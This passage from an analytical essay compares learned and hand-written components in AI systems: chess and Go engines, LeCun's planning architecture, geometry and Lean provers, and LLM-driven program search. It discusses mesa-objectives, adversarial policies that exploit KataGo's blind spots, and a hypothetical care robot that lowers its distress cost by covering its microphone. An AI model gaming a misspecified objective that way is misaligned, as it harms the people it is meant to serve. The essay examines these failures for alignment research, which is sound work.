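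So the second suggestion from Hubinger and colleagues has held up fairly well, but the first has done worse, at least for this kind of training. Leela's developers built the network to work inside a strong hand-written search, and it learned to look ahead anyway. This is probably because they trained it to reproduce the results of searches that an earlier network had guided, and looking ahead helps predict those results.

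The first suggestion could still be true of networks trained in other ways. Stockfish's network has to be very fast because the program runs it on so many positions, and Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on computing time to make inner search less likely. A fair test would compare two networks of the same size and design, one trained to imitate a search and the other only to predict who wins.

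A network can also look ahead without having a mesa-objective, because it can represent future moves without judging them by a goal of its own. But these networks do have at least one tendency that nobody chose. Miłosz and colleagues describe research on a smaller network of the same family that often found the winning move in its middle layers, but the final layer replaced it with a safer one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles where this happens, and attributes the failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead.

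The hand-written search can correct many of these mistakes. Miłosz and colleagues' starting network ranked the solution second in 71% of the puzzles it failed, and a tree search also tries second choices. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's network solved 88.6% of puzzles when it picked moves directly and 99.6% with 400 simulations.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Search does not correct every flaw in a learned evaluator. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that combines a network with tree search much as AlphaGo Zero does. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human. They won by leading KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

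The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help and used it to beat superhuman programs consistently.

KataGo's rules were correct and its search worked as programmed, so the fault most likely lay in the network's estimates and move probabilities. This looks like the last row of the table of A and B, where the network misjudges a whole kind of position and the search keeps running into the same mistake. A much larger search might have gone deep enough to expose the error, but KataGo was already searching enough to beat any human in ordinary play.

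Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness remained in versions of KataGo that had been trained against the attack to judge such positions correctly. Anyone relying on a hand-written search therefore can't assume that its developers will be able to remove a learned blind spot once they know about it.

KataGo's blunders are failures of competence and don't show that it has an aim other than winning. But its search chooses moves by the network's estimate, so when that estimate differs from the chance of winning, the program favors moves with a high estimate over moves more likely to win. If the network were estimating something more important than the outcome of a game, such errors could do as much damage as a wrong aim.

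### LeCun's hard-wired cost

AlphaZero's estimates stay fairly close to its objective because every training game ends in a result that fixed rules can score. Fixed rules can also check formal proofs, which is why DeepMind could use a similar method in its theorem prover AlphaProof. Most tasks outside games and mathematics can't be scored this way.

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a design for machines that plan in the everyday world. Yann LeCun, who was then at Meta, also divided the system into hand-written and learned parts. One module predicts what will happen after an action, another proposes actions, and a cost module scores the predicted results. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the cost as a single number that stands for the agent's level of discomfort. It has two parts:

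- The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, and training cannot change it. It measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a violation of rules that programmers have written in.
- The critic is trainable. It predicts what the intrinsic cost will be later on.

To plan, the system predicts the states s[1], …, s[T] that would follow from a series of actions a[0], …, a[T−1], and searches for the actions that minimize the total cost C(s[0]) + … + C(s[T]). In slides for a talk the same year, LeCun proposed using the resulting plans to train a faster module that can act without planning, much as AlphaGo Zero trains its network to imitate the search.

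LeCun presented the architecture as a path to AI that is controllable and even kind. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that the architecture could lead there only if someone first solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost. When a commenter wrote that this problem seemed to be basically the whole of alignment, Byrnes agreed. He didn't think LeCun's paper had made any progress on alignment, and noted that it contained only a couple of sentences on the subject.

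Suppose engineers build a care robot on this plan, with an intrinsic cost that rises whenever a microphone picks up sounds of distress. The robot could keep this cost low by covering the microphone. The goal would be misspecified even though the engineers could read the code that defines it. The rules of chess define checkmate exactly, but nobody has an equally precise rule for kindness that the engineers could use instead.

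Even if the engineers get the intrinsic cost right, the critic can still be wrong. When the robot plans an hour ahead, it relies on the critic to predict later distress. If people in training were always content when the room was quiet, the critic may predict a low cost for leaving a patient unable to call for help. The critic has the same role here as the network's estimate v in AlphaZero, so the learned part again determines much of what the system optimizes. A planner that looks for the lowest predicted cost will also tend to find plans that the critic wrongly rates as good. The robot's own planner would therefore expose the critic's blind spots, without the hostile opponent that was needed to expose KataGo's in Go.

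Hubinger and colleagues had considered a similar combination of a powerful hand-written optimizer and a model trained to predict the objective. They thought training would have the advantage of selecting the model for accurate predictions, even where an inaccurate prediction would happen to produce good behaviour. But they warned that the training data would still not determine what the model predicts in unfamiliar situations.

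Feedback corrects some of these errors. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days of training, and each gave the network a true result to learn from. A care robot would get far less feedback, and some of its mistakes would be irreversible.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might address these problems. It concedes that the modified design would not be provably safe, and notes that the other practical approaches, such as training a model on human feedback, are not either. The comparison is fair, but those approaches also leave the unknown-objective problem unsolved, and LeCun had claimed more for his design.

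## Symbolic deduction with a learned proposer in geometry and formal proof

Chess and Go programs use learning mainly to judge positions, whereas programs that prove theorems use it mainly to suggest the next step. Hand-written rules then work out what follows from the learned proposer's suggestion. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which proves theorems about points, lines and circles, is useful for measuring how much a proposer adds, because other researchers have replaced its proposer with algebra, hand-written rules or random guesses and tested all the versions on the same 30 problems.

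### One proof

Take the theorem that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe how AlphaGeometry proves simple theorems like this one:

1. A hand-written deduction engine starts from AB = AC and derives everything it can. Its rules have the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". It also turns equal angles, lengths and ratios into linear equations and solves them. Here it runs out of new facts before it reaches the goal.
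2. A language model reads the problem and writes one construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine starts again with D in the diagram. BD now equals DC, so triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides and are congruent. Their angles at B and C are therefore equal. B, D and C lie on one line, so these are also the angles of the original triangle.

The engine cannot do the second step, because its rules only relate points that already exist. Mathematicians call an added object like D an auxiliary construction, and there are infinitely many to choose from. A hard problem can need several. AlphaGeometry added three points to solve Problem 3 of the 2015 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students. The system keeps up to 512 promising sets of constructions at a time and runs the engine on each.

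Trinh and colleagues trained the language model on proofs generated with the symbolic engine. They created nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions, let the engine derive what followed, and traced each conclusion back to the conditions it needed. When a proof used a point that the theorem's statement did not require, they marked that point as an auxiliary construction. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which contained auxiliary constructions. The training data contained no human proofs, so the model's ability to propose useful points came from the engine's hand-written rules.

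### The same 30 problems

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO geometry problems set since 2000, and it solved 25. The engine alone solved 14, or 18 with an older list of hand-written heuristics for adding auxiliary points. The general language model GPT-4 solved none when it wrote whole proofs, and 15 when it suggested auxiliary points to the engine.

A few months later, *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested a technique from the 1970s that involves no learning. Wu's method translates a theorem into polynomial equations and checks algebraically whether the conclusion follows. For the triangle above, put B at (0, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y). The condition AB = AC becomes 1 − 2x = 0, and the claim of equal angles becomes y(1 − 2x) = 0. The second expression is a multiple of the first, so the theorem holds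 and nobody has to think of a midpoint. Wu's method solved 15 problems on a laptop, 14 of them within five seconds each. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of the 15. Trinh and colleagues had reported only ten solved problems for the same method, using a different implementation.

The next challenge came from Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. Their system, HAGeo, has a deduction engine but no neural network. It calculates coordinates for the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet in one point, or a midpoint that lies on a circle for no obvious reason. Such a coincidence often means there is a fact to prove about the point, so HAGeo treats the point as a candidate. In each attempt it adds up to six points, chosen at random from the candidates, and runs the engine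 again. Duan and colleagues also tried adding points purely at random.

| Method | Learned part | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | none | 14 |
| Wu's method | none | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with the older heuristics | none | 18 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine | none | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | small language model | 25 (24 after a correction) |
| Duan and colleagues' engine with random points | none | 25 |
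| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry | small language model | 27 |
| HAGeo | none | 28 |

Duan and colleagues found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs assumes that three points lie on a line without proving it. The figure of 27 predates this correction and would drop to 26 if Wu's method cannot prove that theorem either. For comparison, Sinha and colleagues estimate that the average IMO gold medallist solves 25.9 of these problems and the average silver medallist 22.9.

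### Why 2024 and 2025 disagreed

In 2024, the engine solved 14 of the 30 problems alone, 18 with the best hand-written substitute for the language model, and 25 with the language model itself, which seemed to show that learning made the difference. By the end of 2025, adding random points had matched AlphaGeometry on the same problems and simple rules had beaten it, so learning seemed unnecessary.

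In their 2024 comparison, Trinh and colleagues took care to match AlphaGeometry's computing budget, giving the older heuristics 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half. But those heuristics were fixed templates, such as adding a particular midpoint whenever two other midpoints are present, and they ran on a slow engine. Duan and colleagues found that AlphaGeometry's engine took about 43 seconds on average to process one of the 30 problems, while theirs took under two. With a fast engine, a program has time to test thousands of bad guesses.

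An ablation compares a part with whatever replaces it, so a weak replacement makes the part look indispensable. With its learned proposer, the 2024 system solved 11 more problems than it did with no proposer, 7 more than it did with the templates, and apparently fewer than HAGeo.

Duan and colleagues' comparison is also flawed, because their engine is stronger than AlphaGeometry's. Unlike AlphaGeometry's, it can reason about two differently named points that are in fact the same. A fairer test would put both kinds of proposer on one engine, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did roughly that in *GenesisGeo*. Their engine solved 26 of the 30 problems with HAGeo-style sampling, 28 with a learned proposer of 2 billion weights, and 29 when that proposer was also given the diagram. They warn that the search budgets are not directly comparable. Still, a gap of two or three problems seems more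 believable than either of the earlier results.

The set is also small and fairly easy. Duan and colleagues rate its problems at 2.85 on average, on a difficulty scale from 1 to 7. Many methods now score between 24 and 30, so the set is of little use for comparing them.

### Harder problems

The learned part might still matter more on harder problems, as the 2024 results suggested. On an easier set of 231 problems, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the engine with the older heuristics solved 92.2%. The gap was wider on the olympiad set, where they solved 83% and 60%.

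A learned proposer can shorten the search. Suppose there are 100 plausible points to add at each stage and only one helps. A proof that needs one added point takes up to 100 guesses, and a proof that needs three in a row takes up to a million. If the proposer always has the right point among its first ten suggestions, the three-point proof takes at most a thousand.

Duan and colleagues tested this on 409 olympiad-level problems, rated for difficulty by users of a Chinese mathematics platform. The table shows how many problems each method solved in each difficulty band. AlphaGeometry ran with a smaller search than in its original tests. The other methods had 2,048 attempts, which gave them roughly as many runs of the engine as AlphaGeometry.

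| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 287 |

AlphaGeometry's model and random guessing each solved 15 problems at difficulty 4 and above. HAGeo, whose proposer is hand-written, solved 35 with the same number of attempts. HAGeo did better relative to the others as problems got harder, but it solved only two of the 22 hardest problems even with four times as many attempts.

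This result comes from one small 2024 model run on one engine, and it depends heavily on the settings. When Zhu and colleagues ran AlphaGeometry on nearly the same problems, with a wider and shallower search and a one-hour limit, it solved 112 instead of 177. On their own engine, the text-only learned proposer and the hand-written sampling each solved 270 problems, and the version that also took diagrams as input solved 278.

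The strongest learned system is AlphaGeometry2, which has proposers built on Google's Gemini models and an engine more than 300 times faster than the original's. It runs several searches in parallel that share the facts they have proved. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) translated all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 into 50 statements and report that the system solved 42 of them (84%). The first version solved 27, and the average gold medallist would solve 40.9. AlphaGeometry2 also solved 20 of a set of 30 taken from the hardest problems that experts had nominated for the IMO but that never appeared there.

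AlphaGeometry2's engine solves 16 of the 50 statements without any suggestions, so 26 of its successes depended on auxiliary points. The learned proposer usually could not supply those points without a search. When the program took only the model's likeliest suggestion each time, it solved two of the 26, and with 32 varied suggestions and no search tree it solved nine. For the rest, the engine had to test large numbers of suggestions that did not lead to a proof.

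Zhu and colleagues also ran HAGeo-style sampling on AlphaGeometry2's engine. This combination solved 25 of the familiar 30 problems, and quadrupling the number of attempts did not help. DeepMind's full system solved all 30. This is the best evidence that a strong learned proposer adds something that rules and repeated sampling don't, although DeepMind's searches were also much more elaborate. DeepMind has not released its models, so nobody has been able to run them on the 409 harder problems, where the comparison would be more informative.

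Proofs of the same theorem can also need different numbers of added points. AlphaGeometry2 added 13 points to prove Problem 6 of the 2008 IMO, while HAGeo found a proof that adds only two, both feet of perpendiculars. A problem that seems to need too many added points for guesswork may therefore have a short proof that nobody has noticed.

### AlphaProof

Outside geometry, the learned part seems to matter much more. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose small checking program accepts only valid proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as a relative of AlphaZero, with a proof in place of a game. The position is the list of what is known and what is still to be proved, and a move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof by one step.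 One tactic in the paper's illustration defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, the key idea in a standard proof that there are infinitely many primes.

A neural network with 3 billion weights takes the current position and returns several promising tactics, along with an estimate of how many steps remain. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean and spends more effort where fewer steps seem to remain. Hubert and colleagues changed AlphaZero's search in two main ways. First, a tactic can split a proof into several parts that all need proving, so the search scores such a position by its longest remaining part. Second, because a tactic can contain any expression, the program cannot list every possible tactic, so it samples some from the network and more on the most important paths.

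The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. For the main stage, a Gemini-based model translated about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. A bad translation was still useful because it was a valid statement that AlphaProof could work on. Each attempt that Lean confirmed became training data. This stage used about 80,000 processor-days on TPUs, Google's specialised chips.

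AlphaProof can also keep training while it works on a very hard problem. It generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those before returning to the original. At the 2024 IMO, it proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest of the contest, after several days of computation. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, and the combined score was equivalent to a silver medal.

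Hubert and colleagues varied three things:

- **Search.** Raising the budget from two minutes to 12 hours of TPU time per problem increased the share of past IMO problems solved by over 10 percentage points, with a similar gain on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.
- **Training on variants.** This added another 15 points on both sets, at a cost of hundreds of TPU days per problem.
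- **Main training.** The fully trained network solved about 30% of the past IMO problems with only 300 search steps. Versions from earlier in training could not reach that level even with vastly more search.

The last result is the most relevant to where the competence resides, because it shows that search could not make up for a weaker network. It has the same weakness as the 2024 geometry result, because it compares the network with a worse network and not with a clever hand-written proposer. But a surprise like HAGeo seems less likely here, because HAGeo looks for coincidences in a drawing, and an expression such as n! + 1 has no drawing to search.

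AlphaProof's successors have moved further towards general models. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026), a review of the field, describes several that plan a proof in ordinary language and then fill in the formal steps. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 uses one model to sketch a proof and another to complete it, and solved 33% of a set of problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Harmonic's Aristotle drafts a series of intermediate results, formalises them and revises them when Lean rejects a step. Together with a geometry solver, it reached gold-medal level at the IMO. Numina-Lean-Agent is built around Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, rather than a specialised network like AlphaProof's. It connects Claude Code to Lean, a theorem search engine and other language models, and solved every problem in the 2025 Putnam competition, a result AxiomProver had already reported.

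### Olympiad gold without an engine

General language models have also learned to solve olympiad problems without a deduction engine or formal checker. In 2024, GPT-4's written proofs for the 30 geometry problems were full of errors. Chervonyi and colleagues later listed OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model as solving none of their 50 statements. Ju and Dong report that by 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think had reached gold-medal level at the IMO while reasoning entirely in natural language. The model worked out the consequences of its ideas and rejected bad steps itself, and people judged the result.

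Ju and Dong describe Aletheia, a system built around an advanced version of Deep Think, with separate components that generate, check and revise arguments. It solved six of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published.

These results are evidence that olympiad mathematics doesn't need a symbolic engine, but an engine is still useful. AlphaGeometry2 solved the 2024 IMO's geometry problem within 30 seconds, and HAGeo solved those of 2024 and 2025 in under 20 seconds each on ordinary processors. HAGeo has no learned core, so it has no unknown objective to worry about. For this kind of problem, people can get the right answer from either a readable program or an opaque one.

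### What a closed vocabulary allows

Geometry allows that choice because its vocabulary is fixed. AlphaGeometry's original language expresses everything with nine basic relations, such as "these three points lie on a line" or "these two segments are equal". The engine can derive all the consequences of a new point in seconds, so a bad suggestion wastes almost no time. Sinha and colleagues end their note by comparing IMO geometry to a chess endgame, "fixed with little wiggle room".

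Within those limits, the results are a reason not to infer a general thinker from work that looks inspired. IMO medallists who examined AlphaGeometry2's solutions thought many showed superhuman creativity, yet a program that picks at random among coincidences in a diagram also often finds the auxiliary point a proof needs. By the end of 2025, programmers could write down how to find auxiliary points, without a learned core, for most problems up to moderate olympiad difficulty. For those problems, the first half of step 2 in the argument for a general core, that programmers cannot write the difficult steps by hand, was wrong.

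But a model that only proposes points cannot extend the language it works in. Of the eight statements AlphaGeometry2 did not solve, six involve inequalities or a variable number of points, which its language cannot express. The other two need techniques, such as inversion, that its engine does not include. DeepMind's researchers raised the language's coverage of IMO geometry problems from 66% to 88% by designing new relations themselves. Finding the right concepts is a large part of open-ended research. Ju and Dong expect that systems like AlphaGeometry will not transfer to other areas of mathematics without substantial changes.

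General competence is also used earlier, to translate an ordinary problem into the closed language. Gemini could do this for 33 of 44 IMO problems that the language can express. When Duan and colleagues built their set of 409 problems, GPT-4o translated fewer than 20% correctly without help, and people fixed the rest by hand. So HAGeo's 287 proofs used no learned component, but a general model and human experts had translated the problems.

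Yudkowsky conceded in 2021 that a shallow system with a very deep search might prove important theorems, so these results don't contradict his view. They fit a pattern in which systems rely more on learning when the vocabulary for their steps is more open. In plane geometry, hand-written proposers are still competitive with most learned ones. In Lean, where a step can contain any expression, AlphaProof needed a large trained network. In informal research mathematics, the leading systems are built around a general language model.

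The pattern is only suggestive, because the companies that build these systems already have general models and would probably use them anyway. In Duan and colleagues' geometry results, difficulty alone did not favour the learned proposer. To separate the two explanations, researchers could gradually widen the language while keeping the problems equally difficult, and see when the hand-written proposer starts to fall behind.

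## Evolutionary program search with a language model

A program can describe any computation, so a system that searches for programs has an even more open vocabulary than a theorem prover. It can still have a reliable checker if someone can write code that scores what the programs produce. DeepMind built two influential systems of this kind, FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025). In both, a language model proposes programs, and a hand-written shell runs, scores and stores them.

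### The loop

FunSearch has been used to look for large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, that contains no three points on a line. Three different points lie on a line if their coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. *X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains how FunSearch divides the work between people and a language model. People write a function that checks a set and scores it by the number of points it contains. They also write a function that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. The model writes only the function that gives each point its priority.

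In two dimensions, a very short priority function is enough to find the largest possible cap set. If a point's priority is minus the sum of its coordinates, the program adds (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) and rejects the other five points. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and nobody knows how large a cap set can be. The largest known set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

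FunSearch and similar systems repeat this loop:

1. The shell picks a few high-scoring programs from a database and puts them in a prompt that asks for a better version.
2. The language model writes a new program.
3. The scorer runs the program under a time limit.
4. The shell discards programs that fail and adds the others to the database with their scores.

The language model varies the programs, and the scorer selects among them. Older evolutionary systems changed code by rules that experts often had to design for each problem, whereas a language model needs only an instruction. The model's weights don't change, so the database preserves what the search has found. The database is usually divided into several populations, known as islands, so that one early success does not crowd out every other idea.

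AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and can edit any marked part of a large program. DeepMind has also used it to speed up software for graphics processors.

People choose the scorer, the form an answer can take, the starting program and any hints in the prompt. Mathematicians measure how fast the largest cap sets grow as dimensions are added, and FunSearch raised the proven lower bound on this rate from 2.2180 to 2.2202. Zhai and colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years, and their own system later reached 2.2203. In both cases, for example, people limited the search to smaller objects with a certain symmetry, from which a known construction builds large cap sets. Researchers found that symmetry by analysing one of FunSearch's earlier programs, which they could read even though the model that wrote it is opaque.

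### Random sampling for 20 dollars

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests how much the evolutionary part of the loop adds. It compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. Random sampling gives the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates programs in rounds of 20 and starts afresh after ten rounds. For each new program, it shows the model three programs chosen at random, regardless of score, from those that ran successfully in the previous round.

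The researchers took nine problems from AlphaEvolve's published results. The goal in each is to find a list of numbers, such as the positions of points, that makes one quantity as large or as small as possible. They ran every method with Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the same prompts with few hints, and a budget of $20 per problem. AlphaEvolve's figures come from DeepMind, which probably spent much more and gave its system more expert knowledge.

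| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
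| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so the small differences mean little. But they had tuned ShinkaEvolve slightly in its favour, and nothing in the table suggests its extra machinery helped much.

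AlphaEvolve did far better than the 20-dollar methods on the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size. It raised the record from 592 to 593, while the 20-dollar methods fell more than 150 short. According to Gideoni and colleagues, models tend to build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one, at least in their first answers. AlphaEvolve may have done better because it had a better starting point, a larger budget or both.

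The simple methods also did well outside mathematics. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such contests. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard optimization tasks. But the competition programs almost never ran on the first attempt, so the researchers had to add a step in which the model saw its errors and fixed them.

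### Hints and search spaces

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert advice, such as putting larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this advice and in one of three without it. The same advice made both simple methods worse, probably because it was written to prevent ShinkaEvolve's mistakes. So when each system uses its own prompt, a difference in results can come from the advice rather than the search.

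How people formulate a problem can matter even more. The uncertainty inequality problem is to find a function that makes a certain quantity as small as possible. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with functions built from four terms, and AlphaEvolve's scorer uses the same form. Every method in the table reduced the figure to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3482, an improvement more than ten times as large as the one from searching within the old form. No amount of searching could have produced it before, because the scorer accepted only coefficients for four terms.

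In *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026), the language model writes three functions instead of one program that finds a whole solution. The functions create a first attempt, improve an attempt and make random changes to it, and a hand-written loop combines them. In a test of packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, the system reached a side length of 3.9245, compared with 3.9301 for AlphaEvolve and 3.9296 for the same evolutionary software without the three-part division.

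The same paper lists a result of 3.9249 from conventional optimization software that used no language model. Researchers had written the hexagon problem as a set of equations the software could solve. As in olympiad geometry, a hand-written method came very close to the best learned system once people had put the problem in a suitable form.

### Searching for agent scaffolds

Some researchers use program search to design the shell around a language model. Each candidate program is a scaffold, a fixed series of model calls that tries to answer a question. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an earlier system called ADAS, and random sampling on questions from the AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest. Each scaffold could call a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times per question.

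Every search chose its scaffold by performance on the 2024 contest, and every chosen scaffold scored more than ten percentage points lower on the 2025 contest. A scaffold that asks the model the question five or ten times and takes the most common answer dropped only about five points, and it did better on the 2025 questions than anything the searches had found.

The searches had mostly selected scaffolds that got lucky. They tried each scaffold only three times on each of the 30 questions from 2024, and the researchers' noise estimates imply that such a score has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If a search tests 50 equally good scaffolds, the top scorer will score about five points above its true accuracy by chance. Majority voting also lost five points, perhaps because the 2025 questions were harder. Together, these two effects roughly account for the drop.

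When the researchers retested the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly, random sampling found one about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. The better scoring improved the search's result, but the search still did not clearly beat majority voting, which a person can write in a few lines.

### When the search machinery matters

In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) ablated their own system and reached a different conclusion. Most of the ablations used Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model with 30 billion weights. The full system shows the model a program's ancestors and some programs from elsewhere in the search, uses another prompt to rewrite the instructions, and moves good programs between islands. The researchers compared it with a plain evolutionary loop and with repeated use of the starting prompt, running each version three times.

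The full system found the best solution on every problem but did not have the best average on two of them. When the task was to pack 32 circles into a square, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. Removing either the exchange between islands or the archive that preserves different kinds of programs was enough to lose that lead. With 26 circles, the plain loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to catch up with the full system.

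Zhai and colleagues found that the size of the language model hardly mattered. Their test problem was to find as many five-symbol messages as possible, no two of which could be confused over a noisy channel, using 13 symbols arranged in a ring where each can be mistaken for its neighbours. The best known answer is 9,633 messages. A coding model with 7 billion weights reached it after 796 calls on average, while a general model with 72 billion needed 2,049. One model with 8 billion weights failed in all three runs of 10,000 calls because it did not follow the instructions reliably.

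These averages are rough. The 72-billion-weight model needed 736 calls in one run and 4,199 in another, so three runs per model cannot rule out a twofold difference. The result also comes from one problem on which the model had a lot of help. The search started from a good priority function that FunSearch had found for a smaller version of the problem. In X-evolve, the model also marks places in a program where several options seem reasonable, and a hand-written search tries combinations of them. With this method, the system needed fewer than 11 calls to reach 9,126 messages, compared with more than 2,854 calls without it. The total number of programs tested fell only slightly, so much of the work had moved from the model to the shell.

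### Why the findings are compatible

Once people have fixed the form of the answer, its quality has a limit, which several methods may reach. Assumpção and colleagues ran their system on the 32-circle problem with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, o4-mini and Qwen3-Coder-30B, and the best result with each was 2.93957. A 20-billion-weight model fell short at first but reached the same result with a longer search. In such cases, a better model or a better search mainly reduces the resources needed to reach the limit.

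A stronger model also seems to depend less on the search method. On the 26-circle problem, random sampling with Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2.632 in Gideoni and colleagues' test. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 with Gemini models, but its best run with Qwen3-Coder-30B, in Assumpção and colleagues' test, reached only 2.61551. CodeEvolve reached 2.63598 with the same Qwen model. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different prompts and budgets, but it fits the idea that a good search method can make up for a weaker model.

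The two ablations also measure different things. CodeEvolve's gain over AlphaEvolve on 32 circles is less than 0.1%, which is enough for a mathematical record but is a small part of what the whole system can do. X-evolve's result doesn't mean that the proposer is unimportant. In *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs*, Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025) trained each of three small models on programs found in its own searches, making higher-scoring programs more likely. On three optimization problems, with ten runs for each setting, the trained models found better programs than the same models with fixed weights. AlphaGo Zero similarly improved its search by training its network on search results.

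These results count against the claim that a general learned component must do the hard steps, at least for problems with an exact scorer. A model with 7 billion weights is far from generally competent, yet it repeatedly matched the best known answer to an open problem. But people had chosen the problem, the form of the answer and the starting program. Gideoni and colleagues improved a bound by changing its form, and none of the searches could take that important step.

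### Agents that run experiments

In FunSearch, the model's only information about how a program performs comes from the scorer. Newer systems also give the model tools to investigate. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) assigns each island to one agent that keeps a continuous conversation, edits its program, and can run up to ten experiments before each official evaluation. The paper compares this system with an otherwise identical one whose agents could not run experiments, and with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve.

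In one task, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and the program must put each into a container immediately while using as few containers as possible. One agent started from the usual rule, which puts each item where it fits most tightly. It generated 400 practice sequences and found that 58% of the wasted space was in containers with gaps too small for any item. It estimated, for each amount of room left in a container, how much would end up wasted, and wrote a rule that puts each item where it reduces expected waste the most. In its first official evaluation, this rule cut the excess in containers used over a theoretical minimum from 6.55% to 5.39%.

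On a standard set of test problems, the agents that ran experiments had an average excess of 2.9% to 4.1%, depending on which of three small models they used. The agents without experiments and OpenEvolve both had 5.0% to 5.6%, about the same as the 5.3% of FunSearch's published rule. Those two systems did not differ significantly, so the gain came from the experiments, not the continuous conversation. The experiments made a run several times as expensive, though it still cost less than five dollars. Peng and colleagues have not tested whether stronger models benefit as much.

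The systems also received data from 12 scientific equations to rediscover. The agents with experiments recovered 11, sometimes with negligible extra terms, and those without recovered six. Each system had only one run per equation. In one case, the scorer's fitting routine kept settling on the wrong frequency for a repeating pattern. The agents scanned many frequencies, found the right one and wrote it into the program.

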